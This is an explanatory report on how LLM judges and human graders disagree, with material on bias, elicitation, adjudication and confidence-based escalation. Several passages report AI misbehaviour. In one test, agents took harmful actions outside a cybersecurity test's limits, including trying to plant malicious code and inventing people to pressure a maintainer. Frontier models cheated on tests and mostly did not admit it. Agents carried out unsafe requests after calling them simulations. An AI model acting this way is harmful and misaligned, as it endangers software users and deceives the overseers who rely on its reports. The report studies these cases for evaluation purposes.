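The evidence for a preference based on style alone is weaker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a study in which five models each chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often (interval −0.8 to 4.6) than expected from each text's general appeal and each model's liking for model-written text. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

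The models did share a strong preference for model-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Comparing LLM judges with each other won't reveal a preference that all of them have, but comparing them with people can.

If the company suspects favouritism, it can have judges from unrelated developers grade the same patches. If it is right, the related judge should score the related agent unusually high, even after allowing for how severe each judge is overall. The company can also have another model rewrite both agents' explanations in one style. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The rewriting must not change what the patches do, or the judges will be grading different work.

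### A false gap between people and AI

A judge can grade human work well and still be unsuitable for comparing people with AI. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenGER*, using case-based exam questions in German law. For each of 15 questions, they selected one answer by a person working without AI, one by a person working with AI, and one by a model alone. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer without knowing where it came from. The person who wrote the question also graded each answer.

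Nagl and colleagues used the alternative annotator test to check whether the judge GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader. With the question writer's grade as the reference, the judge passed on the 30 human-written answers, where it matched or beat 60% of the reviewers, but failed on the 15 model-written answers, where it matched or beat none of them. The results were the same with the other reviewers' grades as the reference.

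Small samples probably explain part of the failure. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written answers, and the judge had to beat a reviewer by a statistically clear margin. Coming closer than one reviewer to the other reviewers' grades on six of nine answers wasn't enough to count as a win. But other measures suggest that the judge did do worse on model-written answers. Its correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.64, compared with 0.76 on human-written answers, and its average error was 13.1 points out of 100, compared with 10.8.

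A false gap appears when a judge scores one group more leniently than the other. Larger errors don't create one if they cancel out. Nagl and colleagues report how far six judges' average scores were above or below those of the human reviewers, rounded here to whole points.

| Judge | On human-written answers | On model-written answers | False advantage for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
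| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2 | +1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2 | +6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9 | +17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +7 | +18 | 11 |

Suppose the reviewers would give both people and models an average of 60. Gemini would give people about 67 and models about 78, so anyone relying on its scores would wrongly conclude that AI had overtaken people. Subtracting the same correction from both averages wouldn't remove this gap, because Gemini is more lenient toward models. GPT-5.4-mini failed the replacement test on model-written answers, but it produced no false gap on average.

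Only Gemini's 11-point difference is clearly more than chance, by a rough calculation from the reported spreads. The judges may also be reacting to differences in length or quality between the two groups of answers. Still, five of the six judges favored the models, which fits the shared taste that Żatuchin describes. A team comparing people with AI should therefore have people grade a sample of both kinds of answer, and use those grades to check how lenient the judge is on each.

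In the same benchmark, the gap between two AI systems depended on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini gave its own answers an average of 58.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers 58.9, while the other five judges put GPT-5.4-mini's answers 12 to 25 points behind Sonnet's. Relative to each judge's own average, GPT-5.4-mini scored itself about 7 points higher than the others did, and Sonnet about 9 points lower. This looks like favouritism, but a general preference for its developer's models doesn't explain it, because GPT-5.4-mini also scored GPT-5.4, the larger model from the same developer, lower than the others did. With only 15 answers per system, some of the difference may also be noise.

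A buyer choosing between these two systems would get very different advice depending on the judge, even though each of the other judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini (correlations of 0.92 to 0.97).

### Different constructs and real strengths

Suppose grader 1 in the opening example is the company's test suite and grader 2 is a maintainer. Half of the 100 bugs involve only a crash, and the other half also involve an unwritten house rule. The table shows how many patches each grader accepts.

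| | A, crash only | B, crash only | A, house rule | B, house rule | A, total | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 35 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Maintainer | 35 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 55 | 60 |

The graders agree completely on the simple bugs. The whole interaction between agent and grader comes from 15 patches by agent A that stop the crash but break a house rule. Agent A is better at stopping crashes, while agent B is better at following house rules, which only the maintainer checks.

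Graders measuring different things will disagree about the gap between two agents only if the agents differ in how well they do on those things. If both agents broke house rules equally often, the maintainer would score both lower than the tests do but would report a similar gap. So when graders disagree about the gap, it is often both because they measure different things and because the agents have different strengths, though each explanation needs its own check.

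The company can check whether the graders are measuring different things by again giving them the same question and the same evidence. If they still disagree about the gap, favouritism or some other error is more likely.

To check for a real strength, the company should predict the result on new bugs before running the agents. If B is better at following house rules, it should lead on new bugs that involve them, while A keeps its lead on simple crashes. If the judge simply prefers A's style, A should lead on both kinds of bug. The prediction has to come first because anyone who searches a hundred bugs for a group on which B leads will probably find one by chance.

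### Equal scores can hide a difference

Two agents with the same average score may succeed on different tasks. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the larger set, with about 12,000 questions, models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66% of the questions. Among models that got more than 60% right, the range was 16 to 38%.

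Yang and Wang conclude that models which each answer 70% of questions correctly get different questions right. That doesn't follow when the disagreement rate is low, because two different wrong answers also count as a disagreement. If two such models disagree on 16% of the questions, they could be right on exactly the same ones and give different wrong answers to some of the others. If they disagree on 38%, exactly one of them must be right on at least 16% of the questions. The models then differ despite their equal scores, though the difference may not correspond to any skill that a user would recognise.

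Such differences can change the result when models act as graders. Yang and Wang took essays that trained people had scored in a trial of a reading programme in American primary schools, and had eight language models score them again. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model that came closest to the human estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, while the highest correlation of any model was 0.73. Correlation across all essays can't show whether a grader is slightly harder on one of the trial's two groups.

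The company can look for hidden differences by rerunning both agents on the bugs that only A fixed and those that only B fixed. If which agent fixes a bug changes at random, the results show only that the agents are inconsistent. If the same agent keeps fixing the same bugs while the other fails, the company can look for what those bugs have in common and test its idea on new ones.

### Why two organisations report different scores

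Elicitation is researchers' term for getting a model to show what it can do. An organisation that evaluates a model has to decide how to do this, and its choices include the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of text the model may produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, describes how much these choices matter.

On a simple multiple-choice test, the prompt now has little effect on strong models' scores. One model scored between 74 and 80% under different prompts and settings, and that spread could be due to chance because the test had only 198 questions. The scaffold, the software that runs an agent and gives it tools, has a much larger effect. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

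The choice of service can matter even more for open-weight models, which several companies offer through their own services. Some services cut answers short or return errors. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on two services and below 40% on two others in Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI counted an error that persisted after three retries as a wrong answer, which it normally doesn't do in its published scores. The low scores therefore reflect problems with the services more than the model's capability.

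The right set-up depends on the question. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available product for finding the most that AI can do. A standard scaffold may happen to suit one model, but tuning the scaffold for each model makes it hard to know whether the models or the engineers' work caused a difference in results. A developer that tunes the scaffold for its own model and runs a rival on default settings can't fairly answer either question.

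Differences in how a test is run can change a model's score. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes a joint test in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same model on the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The three teams shared their code and output logs and found that they had extracted answers differently and allowed different lengths of output. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

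On a reading test, the same institutes scored the model at 73.3 (Britain), 77.5 (Singapore) and 82.7 (America). This time the gap came from different prompting rather than a mistake. The American team had spent longer improving its prompt and had asked the model to reason step by step, so its score describes the model with careful prompting, while the other two describe it with basic instructions. The model and both tests are old, but few later comparisons show so clearly that a score gap can come from either an error or a legitimate choice.

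Faults in the test environment can also lower a score. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a later study of cybersecurity tasks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the logs for signs of faults such as missing files or unavailable services. They found such signs in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of another's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Not every fault caused a failure, because a more capable model could often have found a way around it. But the faults could have lowered one model's score more than the other's, which would distort the gap between them.

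The institutes' network has since turned this experience into shared advice. Its ten members completed their first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Developers and outside evaluators may also disagree about which system the test should cover. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken harmful actions outside the limits of a cybersecurity test. Xinhua covered the dispute in Zhang (2026), *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*. The institute ran 122 trials with seven models and found 19 such actions in ten trials, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer.

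Anthropic replied that the set-up didn't represent any model it had deployed, and OpenAI said it didn't reflect ordinary use. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Both sides can be right, because the test is evidence about the models without those safeguards, and the rate of ten trials in 122 is little help in estimating how often the public versions would do the same.

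### When a higher score is better evidence

An agent that fixes a bug has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, but a failure could be due to a lack of ability, an unclear prompt, a missing file or output that was cut short. If the higher of two scores is sound, it is therefore stronger evidence of what a system can do than the lower one. The American score of 82.7 on the reading test shows what the model could achieve with good instructions, and the British score of 73.3 doesn't contradict it.

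When results conflict, the higher score reflects greater capability only if it comes from real successes. According to The Decoder, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench in a test environment that contained each project's later history, including the fixes. The model had read those fixes. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most didn't admit it when asked. Evaluators should therefore read the records of successful attempts as carefully as those of failures.

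A higher score can also be due to luck. Suppose ten organisations test a model that would score 60 on average, and each result has a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the ten results will be about 66 on average, even if no organisation has elicited more from the model than the others. A new run with the same set-up would show whether the higher score holds up.

A lower score can be more useful than a higher one if it comes from conditions closer to actual use. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform with its own staff and prompts may learn more from a test with an ordinary set-up than from a higher score that took a team of specialists weeks to achieve. In a safety test, the worse result is stronger evidence, because one harmful action shows that a system can act harmfully under those conditions, while a clean record may only mean that the testers didn't find the right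 prompt.

A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Seah and colleagues found signs of this "simulation awareness" in some agents' outputs. In some of the Farsi tasks, agents pointed out that a request was unsafe, invented a simulation as the setting and then carried it out anyway. An agent that takes a task for an exercise might do something it would refuse to do in real use, or it might behave better than usual because it expects to be checked. Two organisations could then get different results from the same system because one test looked more realistic. To check for this, they could run the same tasks in a plainly artificial version and a realistic one, and calculate the paired difference for each system. A consistent difference would mean that the system's behaviour depends on how real the task looks, so neither score alone would describe it.

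## What should happen to an output on which graders conflict?

Finding out why graders favour different agents can take weeks, but the company has to accept or reject the invoice patch now. Adjudication means settling a disputed item by a stated procedure that produces one recorded verdict. Before adjudicating, the company should make two quick checks by running the judge again to see whether the verdict changes and by giving the judge the address rule. If the conflict remains, the company can choose among several procedures, which differ in the effort they require and the errors they miss.

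### Independent first verdicts

Every procedure works better if each grader reaches a first verdict without seeing the others' verdicts. A maintainer who knows that the judge approved the patch may look less hard for faults, in which case their approval adds little evidence. The company should also keep the first verdicts after settling the item. Without them it can't calculate agreement, see which grader usually gets overruled, or find out what a different procedure would have decided.

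Medicine provides an example. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina, in five steps from photographs of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade about 1,800 usable photographs. The specialists then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed. Krause and colleagues still had the independent grades, so they could compare the grades reached by discussion with those from a simple vote.

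### Votes, averages and weights

A majority vote requires no grading beyond the first verdicts. Each specialist alone found 74 to 82% of the cases that the group classed as moderate or worse after discussion, and their majority found 88.1%. The majority missed 25 of the 210 cases and graded 22 of them as having no disease. Since the specialists discussed only images on which they differed, in each of those 22 cases one specialist had presumably seen signs that the other two missed or dismissed. A vote fails when only the minority has noticed something real, as would happen if the tests and the judge outvoted the maintainer on the invoice patch.

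Averaging suits numerical scores and is just as easy, but it assumes that the scores are noisy readings of the same quantity. One of the Thai bar answers got 1, 7 and 8 from its three examiners. The average, 5.3, doesn't match any examiner's view. The median, 7, is close to the scores of the two examiners who forgave the missing section of the law. The split was caused by a gap in the regulation, and taking an average or a median leaves that gap in place.

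A team can also give more weight to graders who are right more often. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each grader's accuracy from the verdicts alone. It starts with a provisional verdict on each item, such as the majority's, and counts how often each grader disagrees with it, separately for good and bad items. It uses those rates to calculate how likely each item is to be good, re-estimates the rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

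In the simplest case, good and bad items are equally common and a grader is right with the same probability p on both. Each vote then has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for a grader who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time. The better grader therefore outvotes two of the weaker ones. When both of them disagree with the better grader, the better grader will be right 62% of the time if all three graders' errors are independent.

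The method needs many items, and it goes wrong when graders share errors. If two LLM judges both overlook house rules, they will keep agreeing, so the method will rate them as accurate and the maintainer as careless. Kohli tried it, along with a method that weights judges by accuracy, on the nine judges that were worth about two independent ones. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors, or about 2.4 percentage points where the loss was 22.

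Newer methods need less data. *AGORA* (2026) weights judges with a graded response model, and reports that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to match its accuracy. In tests on 100 randomly chosen panels, AGORA's combined scores followed human ratings more closely than those from the other standard methods. Its advantage over a plain average was largest when the judges differed most in reliability. But the weights come only from the judges' ratings, so they don't remove a bias that all the judges share.

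### A further grader

Two graders can grade every output, with a third grading only those on which they disagree. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this gives the same results as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. It also takes much less grading. If the first two graders each err on 10% of outputs, independently, they disagree on 18%, and the third has to grade only those.

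In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a comparison of portable cameras for photographing the retina, two ophthalmologists graded each eye without seeing each other's grades. When they disagreed about whether disease was present, a third ophthalmologist graded the images, and the median of the three grades became the final grade.

Large essay examinations often have a similar rule. Two readers score each essay independently, and a further reader scores it if the gap between them exceeds a set limit. This saves work on differences that hardly matter, but a gap within the limit can still be important. For example, if the limit is 2 points out of 10 and the pass mark is 5, an essay with scores of 4 and 5 does not go to a further reader, although its readers disagree about whether the candidate passes. A team with a pass mark should therefore also escalate any output that one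 grader passes and another fails.

The additional grader should reach a verdict before reading the earlier verdicts, and needs some advantage over the first two graders, such as knowing the address rule.

### Discussion and expert panels

In a discussion, graders exchange reasons and then give new verdicts, again independently, so that a confident or senior colleague can't simply sway the others. An expert panel is a discussion among specialists, usually for the hardest items. It is the most expensive procedure, but it can correct oversights that a vote would confirm.

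Krause and colleagues compared the specialists' agreed grades with the majority verdicts of three general ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. The most common cause, at 36%, was that one group had missed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% came from marks that looked like disease, such as dust on the lens. In 16%, the groups saw the same spot but classified it differently. A second look can correct the oversights, but the classification problems called for clearer definitions, which the specialists worked out as they went.

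One dispute revealed that some specialists were using a wider zone than others to decide whether a patient had swelling near the centre of the retina. The specialists then reassessed every image that might show the condition, since graders who apply the same wrong rule may agree with each other. If a dispute reveals that two maintainers have different versions of the address rule, the company should likewise reassess every output to which the rule might apply.

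Better labels can also change conclusions about AI systems. Krause and colleagues measured how well two versions of their grading software separated moderate or worse disease from milder cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The newer version scored 0.986 against both the specialists' majority verdicts and the agreed grades, while the older version scored 0.952 against the majority verdicts and 0.942 against the agreed grades. The improvement therefore looked almost a quarter smaller when measured against the majority verdicts. This procedure was feasible because the team used it on only 0.22% of the images for developing the software, plus the test images.

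Regular discussion may also make graders more consistent on later items. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist settled two graders' disputes every week. After eight meetings, the graders' kappa for overall severity was 0.91. They may have agreed partly because they had learned the specialist's mistakes. Meetings can also change the grading criteria. The two people labelling airline conversations, for example, decided to forgive errors that an agent had corrected.

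Discussion among LLM judges has a weaker record. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of answers to closed questions. Every debate scored lower than its best participant did alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points. Voting hardly helped either. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

Judges in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) looked for faulty steps in a model's reasoning. Majority voting was a weak baseline because judges seldom named exactly the same step, so it discarded many real faults. Discussion beat it by roughly 9 to 26 points on a measure that combines faults found with false alarms. Pooling every fault that any judge named achieved most of that gain, and beat discussion in two of six panels. Most of the benefit therefore came from the independent first verdicts, though discussion also removed duplicates and contradictions from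 the list.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each group had one person and two LLM judges, which the researchers had primed with opposite beliefs, one grounded and one erroneous. The models with grounded beliefs improved from 84% to 99% correct after a debate, but after discussing the case within their group, they did no better than before the debate. People made modest gains and kept them. Those with grounded beliefs improved from 65% to 67% after the debate and to 70% after the discussion, and those with erroneous beliefs improved from 33% to 40% and then 42%. A team that wants its LLM judges to discuss a dispute should therefore check their verdicts from before and after the discussion against reference labels, rather than assume the later ones are better.

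### Leaving an item unresolved

Sometimes competent graders still disagree after discussing an output, because the rubric allows both verdicts. The company can then record the output as unresolved, along with both verdicts, the reasons for them and the rule the rubric lacks. It still needs a default action, such as holding the patch back until someone with authority over the rubric decides.

Unresolved items also affect a system's score. If an agent has 70 accepted patches, 22 rejected and 8 unresolved, its score lies between 70 and 78%. Leaving out the 8 gives 76%, which looks precise but depends on which items the graders found difficult. Graders can also use the "unresolved" label to avoid items that take effort, so the company should require a stated reason and count how often each grader uses the label.

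### When to trust a judge and when to escalate

Most teams can't have people grade everything, so they need to decide which of a model judge's verdicts to accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system passes the item to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, it gives no verdict.

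Judges tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues estimate it indirectly. They prompt the judge several times to imitate different graders, each time with a few examples of human verdicts. Their estimate is the average probability that these simulated graders give to the winning verdict.

Setting the threshold requires a calibration set, a sample of items with human verdicts. Suppose the company wants at most 10% of the judge's accepted verdicts to contradict the human ones. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge gives 200 verdicts, of which 12 (6%) contradict people. That rate might be low by chance, so the company calculates an upper limit for the true rate with 90% confidence. The limit is 8.8%, which is below 10%, so the company tries 0.8. The judge now gives 300 verdicts, of which 27 (9%) contradict people.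 The upper limit is now 11.5%, which is above 10%, so the company stops and uses 0.9.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold, α is the permitted rate of disagreement (here 10%), and δ is the risk of an unlucky calibration set (also 10%). In 1,000 trials on summaries with these settings, Jung and colleagues met the target 90.8% of the time, as the theory predicts, while giving a verdict on 55.7% of items. When GPT-4 judged alone and the threshold was based on the observed rate without an upper limit, it met the target in only 47.5% of trials.

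On conversations with chatbots, the method met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of trials and covered 63% of items. It needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the verdicts, but with five simulated graders it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one simulated grader, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once, and coverage fell only to 61%.

The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 patches and contradicts the maintainers on 70 of them, which is within the 10% limit. If 50 of the patches involve house rules, 40 of the 70 errors could be among those 50. The guarantee also concerns agreement with people, so the accepted verdicts can repeat people's mistakes. It doesn't cover the items without a verdict, which tend to be harder. People agreed with each other on 82% of those, compared with 90% of the accepted ones.

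Several 2026 papers build on this method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains a separate confidence estimator, which made the method meet its target more often on all four datasets tested. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* lets an uncertain judge search the web before deciding whether to flag the item for a person.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare two answers in both orders and averages the two preferences. If the judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.95 when A comes first but 0.15 when A comes second, the average is 0.55, so position bias shows up as uncertainty. The paper's rule for setting the threshold is also more permissive. With a limit of 10%, each correct verdict in the calibration set subtracts 0.1 from a total, each error adds 0.9, and the total must be −1 or less. In the company's example, the 300 verdicts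 with 27 errors give −27.3 + 24.3 = −3.0, so the threshold of 0.8 would pass.

SCOPE limits the error rate on average over many possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues limit it for at least 90% of them. SCOPE's average error rates were 9.7 to 9.9% under a limit of 10%, so many individual runs probably exceeded the limit. A company that calibrates once and then relies on the result may prefer Jung and colleagues' stricter rule.

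### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots' answers and tested on others', and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. Other changes did more harm in *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which gave small models new subjects, new categories and lists that lacked the correct option. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when the measure of confidence combined several signs of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 when it was the model's highest probability. About 3 failures would be unsurprising even without any change in the items, so the combined measure held up fairly well.

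A team can look for such changes without new labels. Saeed and colleagues checked whether a model still gave each answer about as often as before. This method detected 95 to 99% of the cases in which some correct answers had become more or less common. Checks on the model's confidence missed these cases.

A new agent can also make an old calibration set misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that even moderate differences in how a judge treats models can distort estimates when one model's calibration data is reused for another. The distortion was greatest in comparisons between models. The company should therefore calibrate on patches from every agent it compares.

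A judge may also be confidently wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, and escalated uncertain items to GPT-6. When its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong 1.5% of the time if the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of the time if the worse answer was more elaborate. On long answers with no source to check against, JEV and two GPT models matched the human labels only 54 to 56% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.96, so no choice of confidence threshold would make their verdicts reliable.

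Escalation saved money under better conditions. On 1,610 pairs of answers, a system built by Li, Miao and colleagues escalated 31% to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 points more accurate. They then used 100 labels to set a threshold for each of two harder kinds of task. On those tasks, the system escalated 74% of pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and cost a quarter less. With about 100 labels, allowing for sampling error when setting the threshold reduced the risk of losing more than 2 points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%.

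Escalation improves accuracy only if the next grader is right where the previous one was wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had JEV and three inexpensive LLM judges apply rubrics to material that people had graded. On JEV's most confident errors, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer; independent errors would have produced about 50%. Escalating from JEV to one of them was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More expensive models from the same developers did no better as the second judge. A maintainer is likely to be more useful than a stronger model for resolving a dispute about a house rule.

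### When a missed failure costs more than a false alarm

A majority vote treats missed failures and false alarms as equally bad, which is wrong when the goal is to find rare but serious failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are real failures, and three graders each catch 80% of the failures and wrongly flag 5% of the good outputs. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

| An output fails if it has a flag from | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
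|---|---|---|---|
| Any grader | 99 | 1 | 1,412 |
| At least two graders | 90 | 10 | 72 |
| All three graders | 51 | 49 | 1 |

Requiring all three flags is the best rule only if a missed failure is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Acting on any single flag is best only if a miss is at least 140 times as bad. Between those values, it is best to follow the majority. These figures assume that graders err independently, and the more errors they share, the more similar the rules' results become.

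A flag can also send an output to a person, who decides what to do with it. If a flag from any grader triggered a review, people would review about 1,500 outputs to find 99 failures, which may be reasonable for medical advice but excessive for clumsy prose.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows why it can be useful to reject an output on fewer votes than a majority when the judges are LLMs. Fourteen models checked feedback that AI systems had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected any feedback at least four models considered invalid caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

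About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so in 1,000 comments the lower bar would catch about 23 of the 75 bad ones and wrongly reject about 42 good ones. It would miss the other 52 or so bad ones because no way of counting votes can detect a fault that hardly any judge notices. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the number four, and they chose it to estimate the overall share of valid feedback accurately. A team that is mainly worried about missing faults might choose a lower number.

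*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges used by MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each judge looked for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a mishandled sign of distress, and together they flagged so many harmless outputs that they wasted analysts' time. The company replaced 16 of the judges with panels. Each panel runs one model up to five times with the same rubric and raises an alert only if every run finds a failure. The company also rewrote most of the rubrics to require clear and serious failures, and chose a model for each judge.

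On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Of these, 24 in the first set and 43 in the second were real failures, so precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The company had tuned the judges on these cases and checked the two sets of flags by different methods, so the improvement on new cases may be smaller.

The unanimity rule probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Rohlfs and colleagues found that going from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by about 40% for three of the most important judges. If the runs had been independent, nearly all the false alarms should have disappeared, so most of them must recur in every run. Four of the five judges without a panel also raised fewer flags, and the company's records suggest that the rubric changes mattered most.

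A unanimity rule could also hide real failures. The company checked for this with 570 synthetic cases of severe failure, and the new judges caught all of them. But people had removed the borderline cases, and some judges were tested on as few as 12 cases. Catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The result shows that the judges still catch blatant failures of the kinds the team thought of. The test did not cover moderate failures or failures that only real pupils' conversations would produce.

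The panel also stops as soon as one run passes an output. This keeps costs low, but if the first run passes the output, nobody learns whether the other four would have failed it. The company records split verdicts without sending them to its main alert queue, and stopping early will leave this record incomplete. Rohlfs and colleagues consider the rule suitable for deciding how to improve a product, where separate safeguards protect pupils, but not for moderating conversations as they happen.

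### When the graders agree on the wrong verdict

Procedures for disputed items don't catch errors that graders share. Suppose two graders each give a pass-or-fail verdict on 10,000 outputs, each is wrong on 10%, and the team escalates every disagreement. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of outputs, or 100, and exactly one is wrong on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, or 1,800. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found between LLM judges, both are wrong on about 450 outputs, and the team escalates about 1,100. If both are wrong on 6% of outputs, each is wrong alone on only 4%, so the team escalates 800 outputs and 600 errors go undetected.

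| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Wrong together on 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated outputs | 1,800 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Shared errors that pass unseen | 100 | 450 | 600 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 89% | 92% |

The last pair of graders has the highest agreement and creates the least work, but it leaves 600 errors, six times as many as the first pair. Even a perfect expert panel wouldn't catch them, because it would never see those outputs.

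The same gap affects reference labels. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, images that had not gone to adjudication kept the grade on which the software and a human grader agreed, so any error they shared would count as a correct answer for both. Similarly, over six months at MagicSchool, a second judge re-examined only the failures that the first had reported, about 140,000 of them, and couldn't confirm 94%. This revealed many false alarms but couldn't reveal failures among the outputs that had passed.

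The remedy is to also check some outputs on which the graders agree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two LLM judges on 3,000 responses, and they disagreed on 252. Without seeing the judges' verdicts, one of the researchers graded all 252 and a random sample of 252 responses on which the judges agreed. The study then weighted the two groups by how common they were and found that one judge, DeepSeek, matched the human on 91.4% of all responses.

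These figures also suggest that most of DeepSeek's errors were on responses where the two judges agreed, so escalating only disagreements would have missed them. DeepSeek differed from the human on 8.6% of the 3,000 responses, or about 260. The human sided with DeepSeek in three-fifths of the disputes and against it in the rest, which accounts for about 100 of the errors. The other 160 or so were among the agreed responses. This estimate is rough because it rests on one person's labels and a small sample of agreed responses.

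The company could have a maintainer grade 300 randomly chosen patches on which the tests and the judge agree, mixed with disputed ones so that the maintainer can't tell which are which. With the error rates above, the shared verdict would be wrong on about 4 of the 300 if the graders' errors were independent, and on about 20 if the graders were wrong together on 6% of all patches. Even if the maintainer found no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%.

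A random sample lets the company estimate how many errors there are, but it finds only a few of them, 20 out of 600 in this case. The company should therefore look for what those 20 have in common. If most of them break a rule about customer records, it can send every patch that touches customer records to a maintainer, even when the other graders agree.

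## What should a team change, and what may it report?

The company can settle every disputed patch, and its graders may still produce the same kinds of disputes next month. To fix the measurement, the company has to find the cause, which five tests can usually narrow down.

### An order of investigation

| Test | Result | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the grading with nothing changed | Verdicts change | Random variation | Combine several runs |
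| Perturb the format (order, wording, layout) | More verdicts change than on a plain repeat | Position bias or sensitivity to the prompt | Grade in both orders, or average over several wordings |
| Have independent experts read the disputed items | The experts split, and each finds the other's verdict reasonable | A rubric that allows several verdicts | Rewrite the rubric, or report both verdicts |
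| Compare what each grader saw and was asked | The conflict disappears once both have the same evidence and question | Missing evidence or different constructs | Complete the evidence, or report separate scores |
| Have every grader score every system | The gap between systems depends on the grader | Favouritism, or a strength that only one grader can detect | Predict the result on new items and test it |

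Repeating and reformatting take little more than computing time, and they show which disputes are stable enough to be worth showing to an expert. Expert reading takes hours of skilled work. It comes before comparing the evidence because two graders' inputs may differ in dozens of ways, and the experts' reasons show which differences matter. Scoring every system with every grader is usually the most expensive step, and its result is hard to interpret while noise, a vague rubric or missing evidence could still explain it.

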